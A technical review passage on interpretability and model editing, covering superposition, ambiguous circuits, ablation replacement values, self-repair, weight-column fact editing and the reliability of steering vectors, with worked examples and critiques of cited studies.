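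Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar attempt to make the dense model write a colon instead of a new line had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

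Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Their work shows that training can produce compact circuits, but it is weaker evidence about the dense models people use, whose circuits for the same simple tasks were much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly found that a substantial share of nonzero weights could be explained individually in sparse transformers but not in dense models.

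### Superposition and shared components

Superposition, the packing of more signals into the activations than there are dimensions, is the main theoretical reason to doubt separability. Suppose a network represents each feature $i$ (a property of the input, such as "this is legal text") by a direction $v_i$ of length 1. If $f_i$ is the strength of the feature, then the activation vector is the sum of all the features present, and a later layer can read off feature $j$ by taking the dot product with $v_j$:

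$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i, \qquad v_j \cdot x = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The last term is interference, which is zero when the feature directions are all at right angles. This is possible only if there are no more features than dimensions. Three features in two dimensions, for example, have to overlap somewhere. They can be spaced 120 degrees apart, which makes each dot product −0.5. Adding one unit of any feature then lowers the reading of each of the other two by half a unit.

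In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so a change along one direction slightly alters the readings of nearly all other features. Networks can work despite this interference in normal use because few features are active at a time and later neurons can filter out weak signals. A steering vector much stronger than the usual signals may produce too much interference to filter out.

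Superposition is also the leading explanation for why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though some researchers dispute this explanation. A neuron might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Silencing that neuron to change how the model handles contracts could also change how the model handles Hebrew.

A behaviour that is spread over many neurons may still be localised in the sense that it lies along a single direction. To find such directions, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In one case they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, many of them easier to interpret than the neurons. But the set depends on how few directions the researchers want each description to use, and on some standard tests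 partly random sets have scored as well as fully trained ones. The same behaviour can be localised in one description of the network and distributed in another, so researchers who claim that a behaviour is localised need to specify the units, such as neurons or directions.

Circuits also share weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Gao and colleagues found that even in the sparse models, harder tasks often relied on concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, in which case better training methods would not remove it entirely.

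The duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found may not conflict with this, because each pair of numbers in their experiment had its own inputs and outputs. When two tasks had inputs and outputs in common, they shared more of the network near those inputs and outputs. All the blocks of a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream, so we might expect more sharing there. This is a guess based on much smaller networks, but it would help explain why dense language models are so hard to separate into parts.

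### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a small network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

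These interpretations can contradict one another. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Someone who wanted to disable the step that detects "both true" would be looking for something that exists in the first account but not in the second.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the steps of each. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons. An intervention that has the predicted effect therefore does not prove that the network computes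 the behaviour the way the researcher supposes.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

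Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can repeat a search to check whether it finds the same circuit, and often it does not. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It cites similar results for a widely used method on transformers, where rewording the prompts changed the circuit markedly.

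How much this matters depends on the aim. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation need not be unique if it is only used to predict or control what the network does. A developer who wants to steer a model can use any site that works and test the result. Removing a behaviour is harder, because if several circuits can each produce it, deleting one may leave another intact. Besides showing that a circuit can produce the behaviour alone, the developer has to delete it and check that the behaviour disappears, then repeat the search with reworded examples to see whether it leads to the same parts.

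## What happens when part of a network is removed?

When someone removes part of a network, the later layers still take that part's output as input, so the experimenter has to substitute some value for it. The choice of value can change the measured effect severalfold, so "we removed it and the behaviour stopped" is harder to interpret than it sounds.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation uses its average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text chosen at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

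$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction on input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its prediction when the part always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No formula gives $a^{*}$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, and later layers use this difference to distinguish the two. The four methods have quite different effects when the network processes the true statement.

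| Method | Replacement value | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Pushes it well past the value for a false statement |
| Mean | 5, if true and false statements are equally common | Removes it |
| Resample | 6 or 4, depending on the text drawn | Leaves it alone or reverses it |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant, probably near 5 | Removes most or all of it |

Ahmad and colleagues put all such replacements on one scale, which they call the dose. If $a$ is the normal activation, $m$ is the midpoint between the two statements and $v$ is the replacement, their formula is equivalent to

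$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

A dose of 1 means no change, 0 means the signal is gone, and −1 means it has reversed. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −5. Mean ablation gives 0 here, but it can also reverse the signal on individual pairs. If another pair of statements produces activations of 5.6 and 5.4, replacing the first with 5 also gives a dose of −5, because the normal difference between the two activations is so small.

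Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Optimal ablation uses a constant, which carries no information about the input, so it deletes as much as the other methods do. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

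They measured this on GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

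The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda found a head for which zero ablation could even give the wrong sign for the head's effect. The head was in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, so only the final normalisation step could respond to its removal. On some tokens the head raised the logit of the correct answer, yet setting its output to zero raised that logit further, because rescaling everything that remained had a larger effect than losing the head's contribution.

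### Removing a part to study it or to change behaviour

Researchers studying part of a network usually remove it only temporarily and on one kind of prompt. To find a circuit, they mainly need to know which parts matter most, so a measurement that is off by a third may still be good enough. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour removes the part on every input, including those where it had a different function, and cares how much of the behaviour remains.

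In each of four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that strongly influenced whether the model judged a statement true. Replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from the opposite statement reduced the model's margin between "true" and "false" by 53 to 57%. That is a large effect for so few neurons in a network with hundreds of thousands, but using this method to stop the behaviour would leave nearly half the margin in place.

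The best replacement value also depends on the purpose. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do a task without the part, so it uses the constant that best preserves performance on that task. Someone who wants the model to stop doing the task would more sensibly choose the constant that does least harm on all other text, provided that the unwanted behaviour still disappears. Resample ablation is unsuitable as a permanent change because it needs a second text and its result varies with that text. Zero ablation only requires setting the part's output weights to zero, and mean ablation also requires adding a constant.

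Researchers also ablate components permanently to cut a model down to those needed for one task. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. They suggest that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their usual range.

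### Removing a direction

A behaviour may lie along a direction that many neurons share, in which case removing whole neurons would take out a good deal else. Directional ablation removes only the part of the activation vector $h$ that points along a unit vector $u$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The dot product $h \cdot u$ is the reading along $u$, and subtracting $(h \cdot u)u$ from $h$ makes that reading zero. This is zero ablation applied to a single direction, and it has the same weakness. If the reading is normally about 5, a reading of zero may be as abnormal as a reading of 10. Adding back $\mu u$, where $\mu$ is the average reading, gives the mean-ablation version.

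At run time, the software that runs the model has to do this subtraction at every layer where the direction might reappear, since a later block can write $u$ back into the residual stream. To make the change permanent, a developer can alter each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream:

$$W' = W - u\,(u^{\top} W)$$

The matrix's output now has no component along $u$ for any input $x$, because $u^{\top}W'x = u^{\top}Wx - (u^{\top}u)(u^{\top}Wx) = 0$. If the developer makes the same change to the embedding matrix, the output matrices of every attention and MLP block, and any constants those blocks add, nothing in the model can write along $u$. This gives the same result as ablating $u$ at run time after every write. The new weights no longer contain what the old ones wrote along $u$, so the developer needs a copy of the original weights to undo the change.

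The formula leaves everything at right angles to $u$ alone, but because of superposition, other features usually overlap with it. Let $u$ stand for flattery and $v$ for deserved praise, with a cosine of 0.3 between them, and suppose that on some input $h = 2u + v$. Before the ablation, the readings are

$$h \cdot u = 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, \qquad h \cdot v = 0.6 + 1 = 1.6$$

Removing $u$ gives $h' = h - 2.3u = v - 0.3u$. The reading along $v$ is then $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$, a fall of 43%. Most of that fall (0.6 of the 0.69) is the amount flattery had added to the praise reading, and a later layer might work better without it. The other 0.09 comes from removing part of $v$ itself, so the ablation would lower the reading from 1 to 0.91 even on an input with deserved praise and no flattery, where $h = v$.

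Removing a target direction reduces the reading of a feature present on its own by a fraction $c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between the feature's direction and the target. The loss is about 0.02% at a cosine of 1/64, which is typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 49% at a cosine of 0.7. The features most similar to the target are therefore most at risk.

A developer who knows $v$ can keep the reading along it unchanged by subtracting along a different vector, $k = (u - 0.3v)/0.91$, which has a reading of 1 along $u$ and 0 along $v$. Then $h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,k$ has a reading of zero along $u$, and its reading along $v$ stays at 1.6, including the 0.6 that came from flattery. This method changes the activations more than ordinary directional ablation does, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between $u$ and $v$. The change is about 5% larger at a cosine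 of 0.3 and 40% larger at 0.7, so it may do more damage to features that the developer has not identified.

### How much of the behaviour comes back

Even a clean removal may have little effect because of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing part. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then added up how much every later layer changed its direct contribution to the model's preferred token. When they removed a middle layer, these changes made up for about 70% of what was lost.

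Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda give a simple version of this second mechanism. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and its signal causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Without the head's signal, the neuron subtracts nothing, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3.

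Deleting a fixed list of compensating neurons along with the removed part would miss most of the repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the repair, though not always the same ones. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where one particular head mattered most, the neuron that compensated most made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

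Backup heads are easier to find once the main heads have been removed. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, and the eight known backups for the name task came near the bottom. The ranking scored 0.60 at telling backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they first removed the three main heads and then ranked the others by how much their importance had grown, the score rose to 0.94. A developer who removes a part should therefore repeat the search on the altered model.

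*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows the process over ten successive removals in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the backup response grew. The heads that normally suppress a word the model is about to copy did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. This weakening is a source of repair that can run out, since it can go no further once the suppression has stopped.

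In the same study, the researchers also cut only the connection from the removed heads to selected backup heads. The backup heads did not compensate as they had after a full removal, so at least part of their response must depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a possible way to predict the response without removing anything. They compared the direction in which an important neuron writes with the directions that later components read. The better the match, the more strongly the later component tended to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. The match does not show whether the component will oppose or reinforce the removed signal. They also found that the normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the response, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly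 reversed a signal and Rushing and Nanda deleted one, which shrinks the residual stream more.

### Activations that no input produces

Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no text would produce. Training never prepared the model for them, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. To limit the problem, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or changing a part's output only along chosen paths. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar limit, as the linear responses they had measured levelled off at doses below −1. A developer can check for such problems by comparing readings after the change with their range on ordinary text.

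Abnormal activations can also make the wrong part of a network look responsible for a behaviour. Subspace patching replaces an activation vector's component along one direction with the component from another prompt. If the output changes to match the other prompt, researchers may conclude that the direction carries the relevant information. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that this conclusion can be mistaken, because the patch may work through a normally dormant pathway.

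A small example network has three activations, $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. On prompt A the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. On prompt B they are $(-1, 0, -1)$ and the output is −1. The first activation differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is zero on both prompts, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

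Now patch prompt A along the direction $w = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third activation altogether. The reading along $w$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ on A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on B, so the patch subtracts $\sqrt{2}\,w$:

$$(1, 0, 1) - (1, 1, 0) = (0, -1, 1), \qquad y = 2(-1) + 1 = -1$$

The output has flipped to match prompt B, although $w$ plays no part in the normal computation. The patch switched on the second activation because the prompts differ in the first. Directional ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing $w$ from prompt A gives $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and an output of 0, and removing it from prompt B also gives 0, so both tests would wrongly suggest that the network uses $w$. Patching the first two activations separately reveals the problem, because neither patch changes the output.

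Ahmad and colleagues describe the claim about dormant pathways as contested. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Neither side disputes the arithmetic above, but they disagree about how often real networks behave like this and which cases should be called illusions.

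If a patch works through a dormant pathway, its effect on one set of prompts gives little reason to expect the same effect on others, where the activation the patch relies on may vary for unrelated reasons. This is a drawback even for someone who only wants to change the output.

### Removing facts from weight columns

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, tried to remove, add and swap facts by editing selected columns of the weight matrices in 21 models. A column is the vector that a matrix multiplies by one incoming activation, such as a neuron's value vector in an MLP block. Cui and colleagues estimated each column's average effect on every word's final score over many prompts, taking the later layers into account. The estimates had the right sign 98.0% of the time for small changes, but the predicted and actual lists of the most affected words overlapped by only 40.7%.

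For a concept such as France or astronomy, they calculated the direction $d$, of length 1, that most favours its words over those of the other concepts. They then edited each selected column $w$:

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot d)\,d$$

With a strength $\alpha$ of 1, this is the weight form of directional ablation, applied to only some of the columns. To steer towards a concept, they added its direction instead. To swap two concepts, they removed one direction and added the other.

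Each model had ten facts to complete, for a total of 210 cases. Cui and colleagues counted only the 66 in which the unedited model gave the expected answer within its 16-token continuation. When they edited columns in all the attention and MLP matrices together, ablation succeeded in 61 of the 66 cases, steering in 28 and swapping in 23. These figures are each method's best result from eight settings, which edited between 0.05% and 5% of the columns.

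For comparison, they edited the same number of other columns of similar size, using a random direction and scaling the change to match. Averaged over every setting, the chosen edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, even with only one random draw per case. But the control changed both the columns and the direction, so we can't tell from it whether choosing the right columns mattered. Editing random columns along the correct direction would have tested that.

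The figure of 61 out of 66 also depends on a generous definition of success. An ablation counted as a success if the original answer was missing from the new text, whatever the model wrote instead. Before one edit, Qwen2.5-3B located the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France". Afterwards it wrote "the 12th arrondissement, is a mosque for Muslims". The edit counted because "France" was gone, but nothing suggests that the model had lost the information that Paris is in France. Steering and swapping had to produce a particular new answer, which may largely explain why they succeeded less often.

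Many of the edits were not really removals either. Cui and colleagues chose the strength $\alpha$ from values between 0.25 and 8, separately for each model and type of edit, according to what worked best on the same ten concepts. The edit multiplies a column's component along $d$ by $(1 - \alpha)$, so a strength of 2 reverses the component, and a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. In one Llama model, an ablation at strength 8 changed the answer for the astronomer William Herschel's area of expertise to organic chemistry. Such an edit pushes the model away from the old answer, much as a strong steering vector would. Choosing the strength on the test facts also makes the success rates look better than they would on new facts.

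Cui and colleagues restored the original weights after each test without checking whether the edits had affected related facts, general benchmark scores or the quality of longer text. Editing 5% of the columns throughout a model, possibly at several times the strength needed for removal, could easily affect other answers. Testing for this would require leaving the edit in place and asking the model about the capital of France, other countries and unrelated subjects.

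## When does adding a direction to the activations work?

Many of the weight edits that Cui and colleagues tried worked by pushing the model away from an old answer rather than deleting that answer. Steering applies a similar push directly to the activations. The push has to be strong enough to change the output but weak enough to keep the text coherent, and the right strength varies from one input to the next.

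### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common method, contrastive activation addition. To steer a model away from flattery, a developer could collect several hundred questions in which a user states a false opinion and the model must choose between options A and B, one of which agrees with the user. The developer shuffles which letter stands for agreement, since otherwise the steering vector might only encode the difference between "A" and "B".

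The developer appends the honest answer to each question, runs the model, and records the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer. This gives $h_i^{+}$ for question $i$. Repeating the process with the flattering answer gives $h_i^{-}$. The steering vector is the average difference over all $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

When the model later answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

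$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ pushes harder towards honesty, and a negative one pushes towards flattery.

Suppose that on some question the flattering answer leads the honest one by 1 logit, and each unit of $v$ shifts the difference by 0.5 logits towards the honest answer. At strength $\alpha$, the honest answer's lead is $-1 + 0.5\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must exceed 2 for the honest answer to be more likely. At $\alpha = 2.5$ it leads by 0.25 logits. If the model samples between the two answers in proportion to their probabilities, it will still flatter the user 44% of the time.

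Adding the vector at the same strength can fail on other questions, either because the model initially favours the flattering answer more strongly or because the vector has a different effect.

| Question | Honest answer's lead without steering | Change per unit of strength | Lead at strength 2.5 | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pull towards flattery | −1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | More than 2 |
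| Strong pull towards flattery | −3 | +0.5 | −1.75 | More than 6 |
| Vector has the opposite effect | −1 | −0.2 | −1.5 | No positive strength works |

A strength of 7 would correct the answer in the middle row, but it would also push every other input nearly three times as hard and make the bottom row worse. These calculations assume the effect is linear in the strength, which is only an approximation once later layers respond to the change. Tan and colleagues use the same approximation to measure how steerable a behaviour is, fitting a line to the average lead of the wanted answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

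### Choosing where to add the vector

Developers usually choose the layer by trying several. Tan and colleagues tested every layer on a validation set and found that nearly the same one worked best across many datasets, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat throughout. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found instead that the best layer depended heavily on the concept. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues scored the choice between two answer tokens in a fixed format, while Robertson and colleagues had a language model judge free text.

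Robertson and colleagues search for the best layer and strength by generating and scoring responses in each trial. Many neighbouring settings work well for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruins the result. To shorten the search, they measure how well the individual difference vectors agree at each layer, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score by 39.8% on average.

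In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses the logit lens to show where the common rule of thumb of steering at the middle layer fails. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. If the top-scoring token is already the right answer, the information is in a form that the output step can use directly.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens gave no correct answers before layer 16 on any of five kinds of task, such as naming capitals or continuing a sequence. But a small trained network recovered most of the answers from layer 15, so the information was present in a form the logit lens could not read. Trying to steer answers from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22. Across 24 other concepts, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how far steering could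 raise the target token's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

These tasks all had single-token answers, which suits the logit lens. Flattery has no single-token answer. Billa found that the direction for refusing requests was already clear at the middle layer of a small Llama model. A developer should therefore expect factual answers and broad behaviours to need different layers.

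The choice of token positions seems to matter less than the choice of layer. Tan and colleagues add the vector only at the last token, while many others add it at every token the model generates. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found little difference between steering the response alone and steering both the question and the response. Some methods, such as inference-time intervention, add directions to the outputs of selected attention heads instead of to the residual stream.

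### Other ways to find a direction

A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell examples with the behaviour from examples without it. It learns a vector $w$ such that $\sigma(w \cdot h)$ is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The developer can then steer along $w$, but the direction that separates the groups best may not be the best one for steering.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The average difference between honest and flattering answers is 2 in the first, which is noisy (variance 4), and 0.2 in the second, which is very consistent (variance 0.01). The mean difference is $(2, 0.2)$. A classifier that accounts for the noise divides each difference by its variance, which gives $(0.5, 20)$, so it relies almost entirely on the second activation. If later layers use only the first, a step along the mean difference affects the output about 40 times as much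 as a step of the same length along the classifier's direction.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind when they steered Llama-3.1-8B to obey the developer's system prompt over a user instruction that contradicted it. A direction calculated as just described separated the two outcomes best, but steering along it raised compliance only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each pair of contradictory instructions, raised it to 0.530.

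*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with mean differences on three small models, and neither method was consistently better. In two of the models, probe directions needed strengths about 20 times as large to have a similar effect. A strength of 5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the length of the vector it multiplies is also known.

Sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, need no examples of a chosen behaviour. Researchers train them to rebuild activation vectors as follows:

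$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly it is present. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and the rebuilt $\hat{h}$ while penalising the use of many features at once, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for a given input. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and steer by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations. Because the label describes the inputs that activate the feature, adding the feature may not change the output in the way the label suggests.

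The developer can also learn the direction by optimisation, freezing the model and adjusting the numbers in $v$ until the steered model assigns a high probability to responses that show the behaviour. This takes more computation than averaging but optimises the model's output directly. On AxBench, which scores steering methods from 0 to 2, Heyman and Vandeputte report scores for Gemma-2-2B of 0.151 with sparse autoencoder features, 0.178 with mean differences, 0.504 with a direction learned in this way and 0.731 with a prompt. The low score for sparse autoencoder features is more surprising because the benchmark takes its concepts from those features.

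### How often steering goes the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets, mostly about a model's stated personality and opinions, and found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect. On several datasets this happened for nearly half the inputs.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Although Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answer letters, some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was B, and others when it was A. Shuffling stops the vector from just encoding a letter, but the model can still be easier to move towards one letter than the other. The vectors also tended to work worse when the system prompt or the user's instructions differed from those used to compute them.

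Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to move about half the inputs each way, so on the worst datasets steering was no more consistent than chance. The measure counts even tiny movements, and an input that moves the wrong way may still get the same answer.

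Braun and colleagues also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven different prompt formats. Some of these vectors were almost at right angles to each other, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average. Steering can therefore work without finding a unique direction for the behaviour.

In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. This figure includes prompts that showed no meaningful shift, while the one-third figure counts only those that moved the wrong way, so the two are not directly comparable. A strength of 8 moved nearly all the resistant prompts, but the responses often became incoherent or went off topic.

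Steering is harder in free text. Fan and colleagues steered three models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million responses. A language model labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the response no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a kappa of 0.83). Between 11% and 23% of responses were successful, depending on the model and method.

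These rates include trials at strengths that were plainly too low or too high, so a developer who tunes the strength should do better. Comparing concepts is more informative. Steering with mean differences on Gemma-2-2B succeeded 12% of the time for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, but 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question. One short instruction in the prompt can usually produce the surface features, so steering is a poor choice for them.

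### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose three examples give the differences $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their average is about $(0.47, 0.27)$, which has a cosine of 0.87 with the two matching differences but −0.12 with the third. If new inputs respond according to their own differences, this vector will help most of them and push the rest slightly the wrong way, though the average effect would look good.

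A related check is to project all the activations onto the steering direction. For behaviours that were easy to steer, the examples with and without the behaviour formed two separate clusters along this direction, while for the others the clusters overlapped. Both checks need only the activations the developer has already collected.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that one fixed vector is too simple to represent many behaviours. Robertson and colleagues think a useful vector often exists but researchers fail to find the right layer and strength for it. Braun's experiments used one layer for every behaviour, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

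But Robertson and colleagues also found a limit to searching. For some concepts, the difference vectors agreed across rewordings of an instruction but pointed in different directions when the question changed. The more their direction changed, the lower the best score found by the search tended to be (a correlation of −0.46). This relationship accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between concepts, so neither explanation is complete. A developer whose vector fails should search other layers before giving up on it, but should check whether the examples agree before running a long search.

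A classifier can also predict the result of steering after the model has started writing. Fan and colleagues generated the first few tokens with steering, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, and trained a classifier on the differences between the two sets of activations. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7 at distinguishing the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect. It recognised over-steering most reliably, and its most common error was mistaking successful steering for steering that was too weak.

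They then used the classifier to choose strengths for each prompt. When they tried only the 20 most promising strengths, they found one that worked almost as often as when they tried every strength, and they generated about 11% as many tokens. This helps with the problem in the table above that different questions need different strengths, but it cannot help where no strength works.

### How too much strength distorts the text

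As Fan and colleagues raised the steering strength, fewer responses were under-steered and more were over-steered, so the success rate rose and then fell. When they steered a model to use emojis while explaining machine learning, a suitable strength added a few emojis to a normal sentence, while too much produced a string of emojis with no explanation.

One reason is the normalisation step before each block. Suppose the original vector $h$ has length 10, and the steering vector is perpendicular to it and has length 1. At strength 10, the combined vector has length $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or about 14.1, so rescaling it to length 10 shrinks everything in $h$ to 71% of its original size. At strength 30, everything in $h$ shrinks to 32%. The model then has a much weaker signal about the question and the text so far. Interference with other features, which grows in proportion to the strength, adds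 to the damage.

An automatic checker may miss this damage or even give damaged responses a higher score. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested conflicting instructions that a program could check, such as a system prompt requiring the present tense and a user demanding the past tense. They chose Llama-3.1-8B for steering because it obeyed the system prompt in only about 10% of such conflicts. At one steering setting, the checker counted 27.6% of responses as obeying the system prompt, although 98.3% of all responses were repetitive loops.

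The checker could also misjudge fluent responses. When a user asked for ways to save money, the steered model avoided the past tense by writing in the future tense: "You will not be able to cook meals from scratch". The checker looked mainly for past-tense verbs, found too few, and recorded the answer as present tense. In another case, the system prompt required the response to begin with "Hello". The steered model began with "Hello", wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation, and then gave a shorter explanation than usual.

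To allow for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a rule-based check of text quality and calculated compliance only among the responses that passed. The rise from 0.132 to 0.530, at a strength of 7, uses this stricter measure. But a setting could damage most responses and still score well on the rest, so a developer would also need to know what share of all responses were both intact and compliant. Compliance hardly changed for two of the eight combinations of instructions, and the results cover only four kinds of conflict in one model.

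### Varying the strength from token to token

A well-written prompt often changes behaviour with less damage than steering does, and Heyman and Vandeputte investigated why. They gave a model an instruction to flatter the user and recorded its response. They then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference represents the prompt's effect as a steering vector at each token. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector of the same size at every token.

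They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$$

If $w \cdot h + b$ is negative at some token, $\lambda(h)$ is zero and no steering is applied there. Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ together so that the steered activations match those of the prompted model as closely as possible. The best version was trained on responses that a judge had found coherent and that showed the intended trait.

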